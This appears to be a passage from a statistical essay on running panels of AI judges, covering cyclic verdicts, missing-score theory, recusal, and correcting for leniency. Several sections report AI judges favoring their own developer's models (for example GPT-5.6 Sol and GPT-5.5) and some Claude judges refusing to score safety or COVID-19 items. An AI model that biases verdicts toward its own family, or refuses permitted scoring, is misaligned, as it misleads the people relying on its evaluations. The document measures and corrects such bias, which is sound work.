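A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every contestant has one win and one loss, so the verdicts produce no ranking, even though A is the best. More prompts would not break the cycle, because each pair would still have the same judge. If the contestants were equal and each judge's taste were a coin toss, a cycle would appear in one panel out of four.

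The margins contain more information than the wins. Adding up each contestant's margins and dividing by three gives +0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, which are the correct differences from the average. This works because the judges' preferences in the example form a cycle and cancel out. A judge that favored only A would make A look better, and with one judge per pair, this bias would be undetectable from the data. A neutral judge that compared all three pairs would help.

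Cycles can also occur without recusal. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic case of three raters who rank the options *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Each rater is consistent, yet majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. A complete panel produces a cycle only when whole rankings conflict in this way. With recusals, a three-family panel can produce one from a single verdict per pair, and no judge makes enough comparisons for anyone to check its consistency.

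A single AI judge can also be inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on answers to AlpacaEval prompts. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted the prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models contradicted one another. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did so on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case, and the order of the answers affected its judgments on over 96% of prompts. Both judges are now old, but later papers report a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes such contradictions as common and worse in weaker judges, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) says cycles are to be expected when the alternatives are nearly equal.

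Averaging over prompts removed most of the problem, and Xu and colleagues found no cycle in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates across 20 contestants. That is reassuring when the same judges compare every pair, but it doesn't apply to three families with recusals, where differences between judges cause the cycle.

The win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this matter when a benchmark ranks models by their win rate against one baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. When they instead had all the models play one another and fitted a single scale to the results, the rank correlation with human preferences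 on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

Recusals create another problem for a single baseline. If the baseline belongs to a judge's family, that judge must recuse from every comparison. If the baseline is unrelated to any judge, all the judges can stay on the panel, but each must still recuse from comparisons involving a contestant from its own family, so the contestants' win rates again come from different sets of judges.

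## When can missing scores be ignored in the analysis?

Once the model includes each judge's leniency, it is reasonable to ignore scores that are missing because of a recusal rule. The analyses so far have treated missing scores this way. This can be badly wrong when a judge was supposed to score an answer but failed to, because such failures can occur mostly on the worst answers.

### Rubin's conditions

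Let $Y$ be all the scores that would exist if every judge scored every contestant, and let $M$ be the pattern of missing scores. Let $Y_{\text{obs}}$ be the data the analyst has, including the identities of judges and contestants, and let $Y_{\text{mis}}$ be the missing scores. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused scores to be missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

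| Case | Chance of the pattern of gaps | Weighing scale |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(M \mid Y) = P(M)$ | The battery runs out |
| Missing at random | $P(M \mid Y) = P(M \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$ | The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows the surface |
| Missing not at random | Depends on $Y_{\text{mis}}$ even given $Y_{\text{obs}}$ | The scale fails more often with heavy objects |

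Scores that are "missing at random" can still follow a strict rule. The term requires only that, given what the analyst knows, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on its value. Rubin showed that likelihood and Bayesian analyses can then ignore why scores are missing, provided the parameters that govern missingness are separate from the ones of interest. For claims about repeated sampling, he also required the data to be "observed at random". The phrase "missing completely at random" came later, according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013).

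Under a published recusal rule, scores are always missing for conflicted pairings and never for others, whatever the scores would have been. Some statisticians call this "covariate-dependent" missingness completely at random. Panel designers can be sure of this because they wrote the rule, but analysts of other data rarely can. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) says that researchers can hardly judge whether Rubin's condition is reasonable for their data.

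The analysis still has to include whatever the recusal rule depends on, here the judge and the contestant. Seaman and colleagues warn that "ignorable" doesn't mean analysts can forget that data are missing. A regression with fixed terms for judges and contestants meets this requirement if it describes the scores well. A plain average doesn't, because it has no term for the judge. Leaving a score out of an average is equivalent to replacing it with the mean of the others. Averaging Gemini's MT-Bench scores without its own judge therefore amounts to assuming that judge would have given it 8.47, over a point less than it gave GPT or Claude.

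Designers might bar a judge from scoring its relatives only if it overrated them in the pilot. Which scores are missing then depends on pilot scores the analyst has seen, so Rubin's condition holds as long as those scores stay in the analysis. If the analyst discards them, the condition fails, because the judge's bias toward a contestant influenced both the pilot score and the decision to bar the judge.

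A table of scores can meet Rubin's condition for ignoring missing values and still be useless for comparing models. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (2023) separates the mechanism, which is why values are missing, from the pattern, which is where they are missing in the table. When two models judge only each other, the mechanism is ignorable, but the table is disconnected because no judge scores both models.

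### Pairings with no chance of a score

The weighing scale sometimes works on a soft surface, and those readings can stand in for the missing ones. A barred pairing of judge and model has no scores to use this way. For the Gemini judge's empty cell, the additive model gives 9.52 and the model with slopes gives 9.99. The published self-score can't show which estimate is right, because it includes any bias the judge has.

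Academic conferences face the same difficulty with reviewers and papers. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, studied a workshop with 95 papers and a conference with 8,450. Both assigned reviewers partly at random to frustrate collusion, and capped the probability of any pairing at about one half. The researchers used this randomness to estimate how expert the reviewers would have been, by their own rating, under other assignment policies. They weighted each review by

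$$W_i = \frac{P_B(Z_i)}{P_A(Z_i)}$$

where $P_A(Z_i)$ is the probability of pairing $i$ under the actual policy and $P_B(Z_i)$ its probability under the alternative. A pairing that had a one-in-four chance and would be certain under the alternative counts four times. If it had no chance, the weight is undefined.

Conflicts of interest give a pairing zero probability by rule. In the study by Saveski and colleagues, these pairings can be ignored because every policy under comparison also bars them. Pairings that only the alternative policy would make cannot be ignored, so the researchers either predicted the missing outcomes with a model or put bounds on them. The most cautious method, Manski bounds, fills every gap first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. The resulting range was too wide to be informative for most of the conference comparisons. The researchers got narrower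 ranges by assuming that a reviewer who matches a paper at least as well on every measure reports at least as much expertise. This held for 80% of the pairs they could check at the workshop and 76% at the conference.

We can compute the same kind of bounds for the MT-Bench panel of Zhu and colleagues. The table below shows Gemini's lead over GPT in the mean of all five judges under different assumptions about the two missing scores.

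| Assumption about each missing score | Gemini's lead over GPT |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1 to 10 | −2.01 to +1.59 |
| Within the range that judge gave other models | −0.42 to +0.52 |
| In the order the three unrelated judges agree on | +0.09 to +0.41 |

All three unrelated judges scored Gemini above GPT and GPT above Llama. If the recused judges would have ranked them the same way, Gemini's judge would have given Gemini at least the 9.71 it gave GPT, and GPT's judge would have given GPT between 6.90 and 8.20. These bounds are enough to put Gemini ahead without assuming constant leniency or straight-line slopes. The estimates from the two models that make those assumptions, 0.12 and 0.19, both fall within the range the bounds allow.

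The ordering assumption is plausible here, since the three unrelated judges agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of contestants. It would fail if a recused judge had unusual preferences. The bounds leave out the noise from the choice of 80 questions, and that noise is about as large as the smallest lead in the last row.

### Which average to estimate

A panel can aim at either of two averages. The common-panel mean is the average over all $K$ judges,

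$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y^*_{jc}$$

where $y^*_{jc}$ is the score judge $j$ would give contestant $c$ without own-family bias. The eligible-judge mean covers only the set $E_c$ of judges allowed to score that contestant:

$$\nu_c = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{j \in E_c} y_{jc}$$

The recused average estimates $\nu_c$ directly, without a model. It is enough for a statement such as "the four other judges gave Gemini 8.47 on average" and for comparing contestants with the same eligible judges, but not for a ranking across developers. A conference evaluating an assignment policy can leave out conflicted pairs because it is estimating the average quality of all its reviews, not comparing papers.

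A leaderboard needs the common-panel mean because it supports a comparison between any two contestants, but part of that mean always comes from a model or a bound. Publishing the recused averages next to it would let readers see how much the adjustment affects the ranking.

A compromise is to compare each pair of contestants using only the judges who scored both. Gemini then leads GPT by 0.16. This method doesn't require filling in missing scores, but the pairwise leads may not form a consistent ranking.

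### Gaps that designers create on purpose

Survey researchers often leave data out deliberately. *Planned Missing Data Designs in Psychological Research* (Graham, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) describes a three-form design, a type of matrix sampling in which each person answers only some of the questions and the researchers combine the results. The questions are split into four equal sets. Everyone gets the first set and two of the other three, so the survey covers 33% more questions than any one person answers, and every pair of sets has some people who answered both. The paper also describes a two-method design, in which most people get only a cheap measure and a few also get an expensive, more valid one. A panel could do the same by having cheap judges score everything and human experts score a random sample.

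Rhemtulla, Savalei and Little (2016) define planned missingness as data that researchers choose at random, in advance, to leave out. The random allocation of prompts to judges in the previous sections fits that definition. Recusal is also planned in advance, but it isn't random. When questions are left out at random, the people who never saw a question resemble those who did, so the observed answers can stand in for the missing ones. No observed scores can stand in this way for a judge's unbiased opinion of its own model.

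Tests that come in several forms use linking items, questions that appear on more than one form. Without them, a low average on one form could mean harder questions or weaker students. Comparing the groups on the shared questions puts the rest of each form on a common scale.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a similar plan with ten physicians. All ten marked the answers to a common core of 200 questions. Nine of them split another 3,600, with two physicians per question, so each marked 1,000 questions instead of 3,800. The tenth marked one of those 3,600 only if the first two physicians left the verdict on any of its answers unresolved. The tenth physician's missing scores are therefore missing at random but not completely at random, because which scores are missing depends on marks the analyst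 can see. A plain average of that physician's marks would mostly reflect disputed questions, but the common core allows a fair comparison with the other nine.

Contestants with no relative among the judges serve as linking items, but their scores can't show how a judge would score contestants from its own family.

### When a judge fails to score an answer

AI judges also leave unplanned gaps in the scores when they refuse, run out of time, return text the software can't read, or say they can't decide. Whether such a gap is harmless depends on what caused it.

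A refusal triggered by the question affects all contestants alike. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found that their Claude judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer. The provider's interface returns a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, and eight of the project's reports had averaged the other four questions without mentioning the gap. Comparisons between models on those four questions were still fair, but the scores didn't cover the two questions that were most sensitive for the judge.

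Refusal rates also vary greatly between judges. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other 23 never refused. As a result, two judges' average scores can cover different sets of questions.

Missing scores are dangerous to ignore when the answer itself causes the gap. In the dental study by DeShong and colleagues, 35 answers from one contestant ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. The Gemma judge failed to score 5 of these 35 for completeness (14%), compared with 50 of all 1,200 answers (4%). The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because dropping unscored answers removes a larger share of the bad answers than of the good ones. Time limits could similarly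 leave very long answers unscored more often.

Human experts sometimes abstain because a question is hard. The median physician in the German study abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, including two that never abstained. These seven left fewer scores missing, but some of the scores they gave may be guesses.

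### How refusals can reverse a ranking

Suppose one judge is asked to score 100 answers each from contestants E and F on a scale of 1 to 10, but refuses to score four out of every five dangerous answers.

| | Contestant E | Contestant F |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80, worth 8.0 each | 95, worth 7.6 each |
| Dangerous answers | 20, worth 2.0 each | 5, worth 2.0 each |
| Answers the judge refuses to score | 16 | 4 |
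| Mean of all 100 answers | 6.80 | 7.32 |
| Mean of the scored answers | 7.71 | 7.54 |

Contestant F is better by half a point, but E comes out ahead because its bad answers have mostly disappeared. In general, the error in the mean is

$$\bar y_{\text{scored}} - \bar y_{\text{all}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the judge scores an answer and $y$ is the score it would give. If refusals are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and the mean is right. For contestant E, the covariance is 0.77 and the average chance is 0.84, which gives the error of 0.91.

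Correcting for leniency doesn't help, because it moves E and F by the same amount. Using only the prompts where both contestants have a score doesn't help either. If their dangerous answers are to different prompts, 80 prompts remain, and E still leads 7.70 to 7.53.

### What to do about failures

The software should record why each score is missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues separate verdicts, refusals and malformed output, and note that providers label refusals differently, so a program that recognizes only one label will undercount them. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports judges that returned correctly formatted but empty results, which can look like successes. Designers can use these records to compare failure rates between contestants.

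A contestant's refusal differs from a judge's because it is an answer to the question being scored. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts a contestant's refusals as wrong, so no model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. Giving a contestant zero because the judge refused would penalize it for another model's behavior.

Retrying can fix timeouts and other chance failures, but it is less useful for a judge that runs with its randomness turned off. When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items on such judges, they got the same gaps. Every contestant should get the same number of retries, and the first valid score should count.

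If retries fail, a substitute judge can take over under a rule fixed in advance. The substitute has to be eligible to judge the contestants involved, and it should score all of their answers to that prompt, not only the refused one, so that the same judge scores them all.

Any scores that are still missing need bounds on their possible values. Saveski and colleagues treated reviews as missing at random when a reviewer submitted none, since that reviewer was probably just busy, but bounded the missing scores when a reviewer submitted only some reviews. Panel designers can likewise treat scores as missing at random when a provider withdraws a judge, and bound them when a judge skips particular answers.

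In the invented example, the refused answers could be worth anything from 1 to 10. Contestant E's mean then lies between 6.64 and 8.08 and F's between 7.28 and 7.64, so either could rank higher. But there are only 20 refused answers, so a person could read them. If none deserves more than a 4, E scores at most 7.12 and F at least 7.28, so F ranks higher.

The bounds are often narrow enough. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 yes-or-no judgments from seven models, of which 5.8% were unreadable. Counting those as yes, counting them as no, or dropping them changed the estimated error rate by less than 0.02 for five of the models and by at most 0.061 for the other two. Failures may also come mostly from a few judges. In *AMEL* (2026), 7.1% of 84,088 responses were unreadable, but the rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for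 Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing one or two judges after a pilot might prevent most of the failures.

### Filling in the empty cells

Filling each gap with a prediction from the additive model gives the same adjusted scores as leaving the gaps empty, because the predictions fit that model exactly. The standard errors still shrink, because the software counts the predictions as observed scores.

On the MT-Bench table, the twenty real scores leave 11 degrees of freedom and an error variance of 0.225 per cell. Filling in the diagonal adds five cells with no error but no new scores. The software then reports 16 degrees of freedom and a variance of 0.155. The standard error of a gap between two contestants falls from 0.35 to 0.25, so Claude's lead of 0.73 over Llama goes from 2.1 standard errors to 2.9.

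*The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (US National Academies, 2010) warns that every analysis of incomplete data rests on untestable assumptions about the missing values, and that users of single imputation, which fills each gap once, are often unaware of them. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with random variation, which can keep the standard errors accurate. For a barred pairing, though, the filled-in values still come from the imputation model, so an analyst may as well fit that model to the real scores.

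## Is it better to recuse, to use only neutral judges, or to correct conflicted scores?

Designers of a panel with conflicted judges can keep every score, recuse those judges and adjust for leniency, use only neutral judges, or keep the conflicted scores and estimate their bias. Using only neutral judges is simplest if enough of them are capable. Otherwise, recusal with an adjustment is nearly as precise as using neutral judges, for the same number of judge calls. Keeping conflicted scores in the ranking works well only if own-family bias is about equal for every contestant.

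### Keeping every score

Suppose $K$ judges score every contestant, and contestant $i$ has one relative on the panel, which gives it $\delta_i$ points of own-family bias. The judges' leniencies cancel in a complete table, but the bias raises the contestant's mean by $\delta_i/K$. Apart from noise, the gap between two contestants is

$$\bar y_i - \bar y_k = (q_i - q_k) + \frac{\delta_i - \delta_k}{K}$$

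Equal biases cancel, but a contestant with no relative on the panel gets no boost, so it loses $\delta/K$ to every contestant with one relative there. If a developer supplies $n$ equally biased judges, its models gain $n\delta/K$.

On the MT-Bench panel of Zhu and colleagues, when the model included a separate slope for each judge, GPT still scored its own family 0.72 points higher than expected, while Gemini scored its own 0.11 points lower. A sixth contestant with no judge on the panel would therefore have lost about 0.14 points relative to GPT and none relative to Gemini.

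*AlienBench* keeps every score. Its three judges have equal weight, so each contributes a third of a contestant's score. Four of the ten contestants are related to a judge, including Claude Opus 5.5, which finished 0.17 points ahead of the unrelated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A bias of 0.51 points from the related judge, on a scale of 0 to 10, could produce that lead, but the ranks show no sign of such a bias.

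### What recusal costs

When $K$ models judge one another and each recuses from its own answers, the adjusted scores are as precise as those from

$$\frac{K(K-2)}{K-1}$$

neutral judges that score everything. This follows from the variance formula for balanced incomplete blocks. Three conflicted judges are worth 1.5 neutral ones, five are worth 3.75, and twelve are worth 10.9. The loss is $K/(K-1)$ judges, slightly more than one on all but the smallest panels.

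Deleting a score can do more harm than the bias in it. Recusal adds $2\sigma^2/(K(K-2))$ to the variance of a gap, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one cell, and it removes a squared bias of $(\delta_i-\delta_k)^2/K^2$. It reduces the expected squared error only if

$$|\delta_i - \delta_k| > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-2}}$$

With the additive model's $\sigma$ of 0.47 on MT-Bench, recusal is better only if the two biases differ by more than 0.87 points. The model's bias estimates for GPT and Gemini differ by only 0.44, so by this test the panel should have kept their self-scores. But most of that $\sigma$ came from differences in how widely the judges spread their scores. When the model gives each judge its own slope, the threshold falls to a few tenths of a point and the estimated biases differ by 0.83, which favors recusal.

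Squared error also ignores the source of an error. A judge's chance liking for a contestant favors no one in advance, but own-family bias favors the developers who supply the judges, and a developer could increase it through training. This is a reason to recuse even when the expected accuracy gain is small.

### Using only neutral judges

With $K$ contestants, $K-1$ neutral judges make $K(K-1)$ calls per prompt, the same number as $K$ conflicted judges that each skip their own model. For five contestants, both panels make 20 calls, but the neutral panel is equivalent to 4 judges and the recusing panel to 3.75. The neutral panel also has no missing scores, so its plain averages are fair and nobody has to estimate what a recused judge would have given.

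The difference in precision is small, so differences in judge quality can easily outweigh it. With five contestants, the neutral panel loses its advantage if its judges' error variance is more than 7% higher. That will often happen, because many of the strongest judges are contestants.

Still, neutral judges solve a problem that recusal doesn't, because a recused judge continues to score the models that compete with its own family. In *K-Bench*, for example, nine models carry out 178 scientific requests from real users, and three judges score the results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, are also contestants, while the third, Qwen3.8 Max, is neutral.

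*K-Bench* measures self-preference by comparing how far a judge places itself above the other contestants with how far the other two judges place it above them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives

$$(7.90 - 5.06) - (8.10 - 6.09) = 0.83$$

The same calculation gives 0.11 for Grok. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first overall, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but both other judges ranked Claude first. The published averages show how each policy would change GPT's lead.

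| Policy | GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Keep every score | +0.42 |
| Recuse judges from their families, plain average | +0.49 |
| Recuse judges from their families, adjust for leniency | +0.12 |
| Use only Qwen, the neutral judge | −0.09 |
| Use Qwen and Grok, which are unrelated to both models | −0.12 |

Plain averaging after recusal increases GPT's lead, because the GPT judge, the strictest of the three, no longer scores GPT. Adjusting for leniency removes most of the lead, but GPT stays ahead. The adjustment treats the GPT judge as 1.1 points stricter than the other two on average, but that judge was 1.8 points stricter on Claude. The extra 0.7 points, averaged over three judges, lowered Claude's score by 0.24.

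The GPT judge may not have singled Claude out. It scored the other strong, unrelated models 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the other judges did, and the three weakest only 0.4 to 0.8 lower, partly because those models' scores had less room to fall. A single leniency figure therefore understates its strictness toward all the strong rivals. Whether or not it singled Claude out, the remedy is to compare GPT and Claude using only judges unrelated to both. Those judges put Claude ahead by too little to settle the order, and *K-Bench* treats first place as unresolved.

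It recommends either excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges that the conflicted ones can't form a majority. Adding judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With two more neutral judges, the GPT judge's additional strictness would lower Claude's score by 0.14 points instead of 0.24. Adding a judge is fairly cheap, at least on this benchmark. The three judges cost $997 in total, so another at the average price would add about $330, compared with the $3,649 spent on running the contestants.

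### Estimating the bias

The fourth policy keeps the conflicted scores and adds a term for own-family bias to the additive model:

$$y_{jc} = q_c + \ell_j + \delta_c f_{jc} + e_{jc}$$

Here $f_{jc}$ is 1 if judge $j$ and contestant $c$ are related and 0 otherwise.

If every contestant has one related judge and its own $\delta_c$, the comparisons are exactly the same as if the conflicted scores had been deleted. Each $\delta_c$ appears in only one cell, so the fit can match that cell perfectly whatever the values of quality and leniency. The conflicted cells then add nothing to the sum of squared errors, and the other cells alone determine the qualities and leniencies. The standard errors are also the same, because including the conflicted scores adds one score and one unknown for each contestant. The conflicted scores are still useful because the estimated $\delta_c$ measures each judge's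 bias. If a contestant has several related judges, the equivalence requires a separate term for each conflicted cell.

Using one shared $\delta$ for all contestants is more precise because it assumes that all the biases are equal. When $K$ models judge one another and themselves, the estimate of $\delta$ is the average difference between a model's score for itself and its peers' scores for it. On MT-Bench, this is 0.68. The fit subtracts 0.68/5 = 0.14 from every contestant's mean, so the gaps between contestants are the same as in the complete table. Gemini's lead over GPT is 0.03, compared with 0.12 when each contestant has its own term.

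So when each contestant has exactly one related judge on the panel, fitting a shared bias produces the same ranking as ignoring the bias. The shared term makes a difference when some contestants have no related judge, because the fit subtracts 0.14 from the other contestants' scores and nothing from theirs. The table gives the variance of a gap, in multiples of $\sigma^2$, on a panel of five models that judge one another.

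| Gap | Separate terms, or deletion | One shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Between two of the five judges' own models | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Between one of them and a single outside contestant | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The gain in precision is real only if the biases are nearly equal, and the MT-Bench estimates were not.

A compromise is to treat the biases as random draws and pull each estimate partway toward their average. This would put Gemini's lead between 0.03 and 0.12. Five self-scores provide little information about how far to pull the estimates.

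### A shared bias in medical judging

Afrasyab fitted a shared term in a study of how models respond when medical information is missing. The study used 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models answered every shortened conversation, giving 200 answers. The same four models then judged whether each answer was appropriate, meaning that it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a question instead of giving confident, definitive advice. These are the percentages they approved, with each model's approval of its own answers in bold.

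| Judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | **86** | 84 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | **94** | 78 | 78 | 72 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90 | 67 | **74** | 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 64 | 74 | **72** |

GPT approved its own answers 16 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but it was also the most lenient judge of other models' answers. After subtracting that leniency, Afrasyab found that GPT still favored its own answers by 11 points. Grok approved its own answers 5 points less often than the other judges did, but it was strict with every model. After adjusting for that strictness, it favored its own answers by 4 points.

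A logistic regression on the individual votes combined the four:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})} = \alpha_c + \lambda_j + \beta f_{jc}$$

The contestant effect $\alpha_c$ represents quality, the judge effect $\lambda_j$ represents leniency, and $\beta$ is the shared bias toward answers from the judge's own provider. The estimate of $\beta$ was +0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.56. A bias of that size would raise a 70% chance of approval to about 77%.

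Afrasyab tested this by trying all 24 ways of matching the four judges to the four contestants as their "own" judges. Only the real assignment gave an effect this strong, so $p$ = 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the smallest $p$-value this test can produce with four judges. The evidence for any single judge is weaker. For example, GPT's own coefficient was +0.52, with an interval from −0.10 to +1.35. Because each provider had only one contestant and one judge, the study can't distinguish favoritism toward a provider from familiarity with the model's own style.

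GPT came second under the original plan of using GPT-5.5 as the only judge, and third with all four judges. The last column below shows the published percentages after the additive adjustment.

| Contestant | GPT-5.5 as only judge | All four judges | Own judge recused, plain average | Own judge recused, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
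| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 65.4 |

Afrasyab presents the plain averages after recusal only as a sensitivity check, because each contestant faces a different trio of judges, some harsher than others. That caution was right, because GPT loses the most lenient judge and Grok loses the strictest, which widens the gap between them. GPT trails Grok by 9.0 points in the plain averages and by 5.5 after adjustment.

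The panel's order stayed the same when the study dropped any one judge's scores for all contestants. Claude came first in all 5,000 random resamples of the prompts, and Gemini came last in 87%. GPT ranked second only when it judged alone. With four judges, even a noticeable bias didn't change the order.

### Publishing each judge's leniency

A leaderboard that adds new models over time would have to run its whole panel again for each one, unless it already knew how lenient each judge was. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, estimated leniencies for this purpose. Their benchmark has 820 problems, and they calibrated five judges on answers from 53 configurations, mostly models at different thinking settings. They converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds and fitted, in the symbols used here,

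$$y_{jcp} = a_p(\theta_c - b_p) + \ell_j + e_{jcp}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the contestant's ability, $b_p$ is the problem's difficulty and $a_p$ is how sharply the problem separates strong contestants from weak ones. The leniencies ran from −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash, a spread about a third as wide as the whole range of abilities.

Patel and colleagues published the judges' leniencies and the parameters for the 615 public problems, so anyone can score a new model with one of the five judges and subtract that judge's leniency. In a test on their own data, a single judge reproduced the five-judge ability estimate with an average error of about 0.13, and no configuration moved more than three places in the ranking. Without the correction, the average error was 0.15 to 0.36, depending on the judge.

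Publishing each judge's leniency makes recusal much easier, because a new model can skip its own family's judge and still get a score on the common scale. The models in the new run don't have to share a judge, since the earlier calibration already links the judges. One judge is enough to place a model roughly, but not to distinguish it from models with similar scores, because the average error of 0.13 is more than twice the leaderboard's usual margin of error of about 0.05. A sixth judge would first have to score the calibration answers.

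The model has no term for judges scoring their own developer's models differently. Google supplies three of the five judges, and OpenAI and Anthropic supply one each. Of the 46 model configurations on the leaderboard, 42 come from those three companies and the other four from Meta, where the benchmark's developers work. If every judge favored its own developer's models by $\delta$, the five-judge scores would rise by $3\delta/5$ for Google's models, by $\delta/5$ for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and not at all for Meta's.

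The published ranks show no obvious favoritism, though. GPT-5.4 Mini ranked two of its own three configurations lower than any other judge did. A cautious user could still pick a judge unrelated to the new model and re-estimate that judge's leniency using only unrelated contestants.

### Errors that judges share

None of the four policies removes an error that all the judges share, and neutral judges may share it too. *AlienBench* notes that changing the panel's composition can't remove agreement that comes from overlapping training data.

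If any two judges' errors have the same correlation $\rho$, a panel of $K$ judges is worth

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At the average correlation of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues found, five judges are worth 1.87 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.4. Recusal would reduce the panel of five from 1.87 to 1.74, a much smaller loss than the shared errors cause. These figures assume that errors about whole contestants correlate as strongly as errors on single answers. Shared errors that affect every contestant equally, such as a general permissiveness, cancel out of comparisons.

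The medical study contains direct evidence that the judges share errors. Two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The stricter clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. Of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, the four judges approved 17, 16, 12 and 9. All four approved eight of these answers, compared with about two if they had erred independently.

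As a result, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that the judges approved unanimously. Some of these rejections may reflect a different standard rather than mistakes by the judges, because the two clinicians disagreed on 26% of the answers.

Pooling the judges didn't clearly help. Afrasyab measured agreement with the stricter clinician using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 when approval required at least two of the four judges, 0.56 when it required all four, and 0.55 for Grok alone. With 50 answers, these estimates are too imprecise to show which rule is better.

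A majority vote can also hide that two judges score runs alike. In 335 *K-Bench* runs, two judges predicted that the user would be fully satisfied and one didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol was the one that didn't in 311 of them. Qwen and Grok ranked the runs very similarly (a correlation of 0.89), so the majority vote mostly reflected their shared ratings. No human scored the runs, so nobody knows whether the strict judge or the lenient pair was closer to an expert's view.

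Human labels can correct a panel's shared errors, but separating close contestants takes many labels. In the medical study, a rule requiring three of the four judges to approve disagreed with the stricter clinician on 15 of 50 answers. If errors on different answers are independent, checking the gap between two contestants to within a standard error of 3 percentage points would take about 600 labeled answers from each. A smaller sample can still show that the whole panel is too permissive, as it did in this study.

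### Choosing a policy

| Panel | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough neutral judges, about as accurate as the conflicted ones | Use only the neutral judges | Plain averages are fair, and there are no empty cells to estimate |
| Five or more families, and the best judges are contestants | Recuse and adjust for leniency; collect the conflicted scores separately | Recusal costs little more than one judge, and the conflicted scores measure the bias |
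| Three or four families | Recuse, adjust and add at least one neutral judge | Three conflicted judges are worth only 1.5 neutral ones |
| Two families | Use neutral judges | After recusal, the families' own judges can't link them |
| One judge per contestant, and a pilot finds nearly equal biases | Keep every score | Equal biases cancel |
| Some contestants have no judge, and a pilot finds nearly equal biases | Keep every score and fit one shared term | Contestants with no judge would otherwise lose $\delta/K$ |
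| A conflicted judge is unusually harsh on its relative's close rival | Compare the two through judges unrelated to both | Adjusting for leniency removes only the judge's average harshness |
| A leaderboard that adds models over time | Publish each judge's leniency and score new models with unrelated judges | New models get comparable scores without a full panel run |
| Any panel whose scores must match expert judgment | Add human labels for a random sample | No choice among AI judges removes the errors they share |
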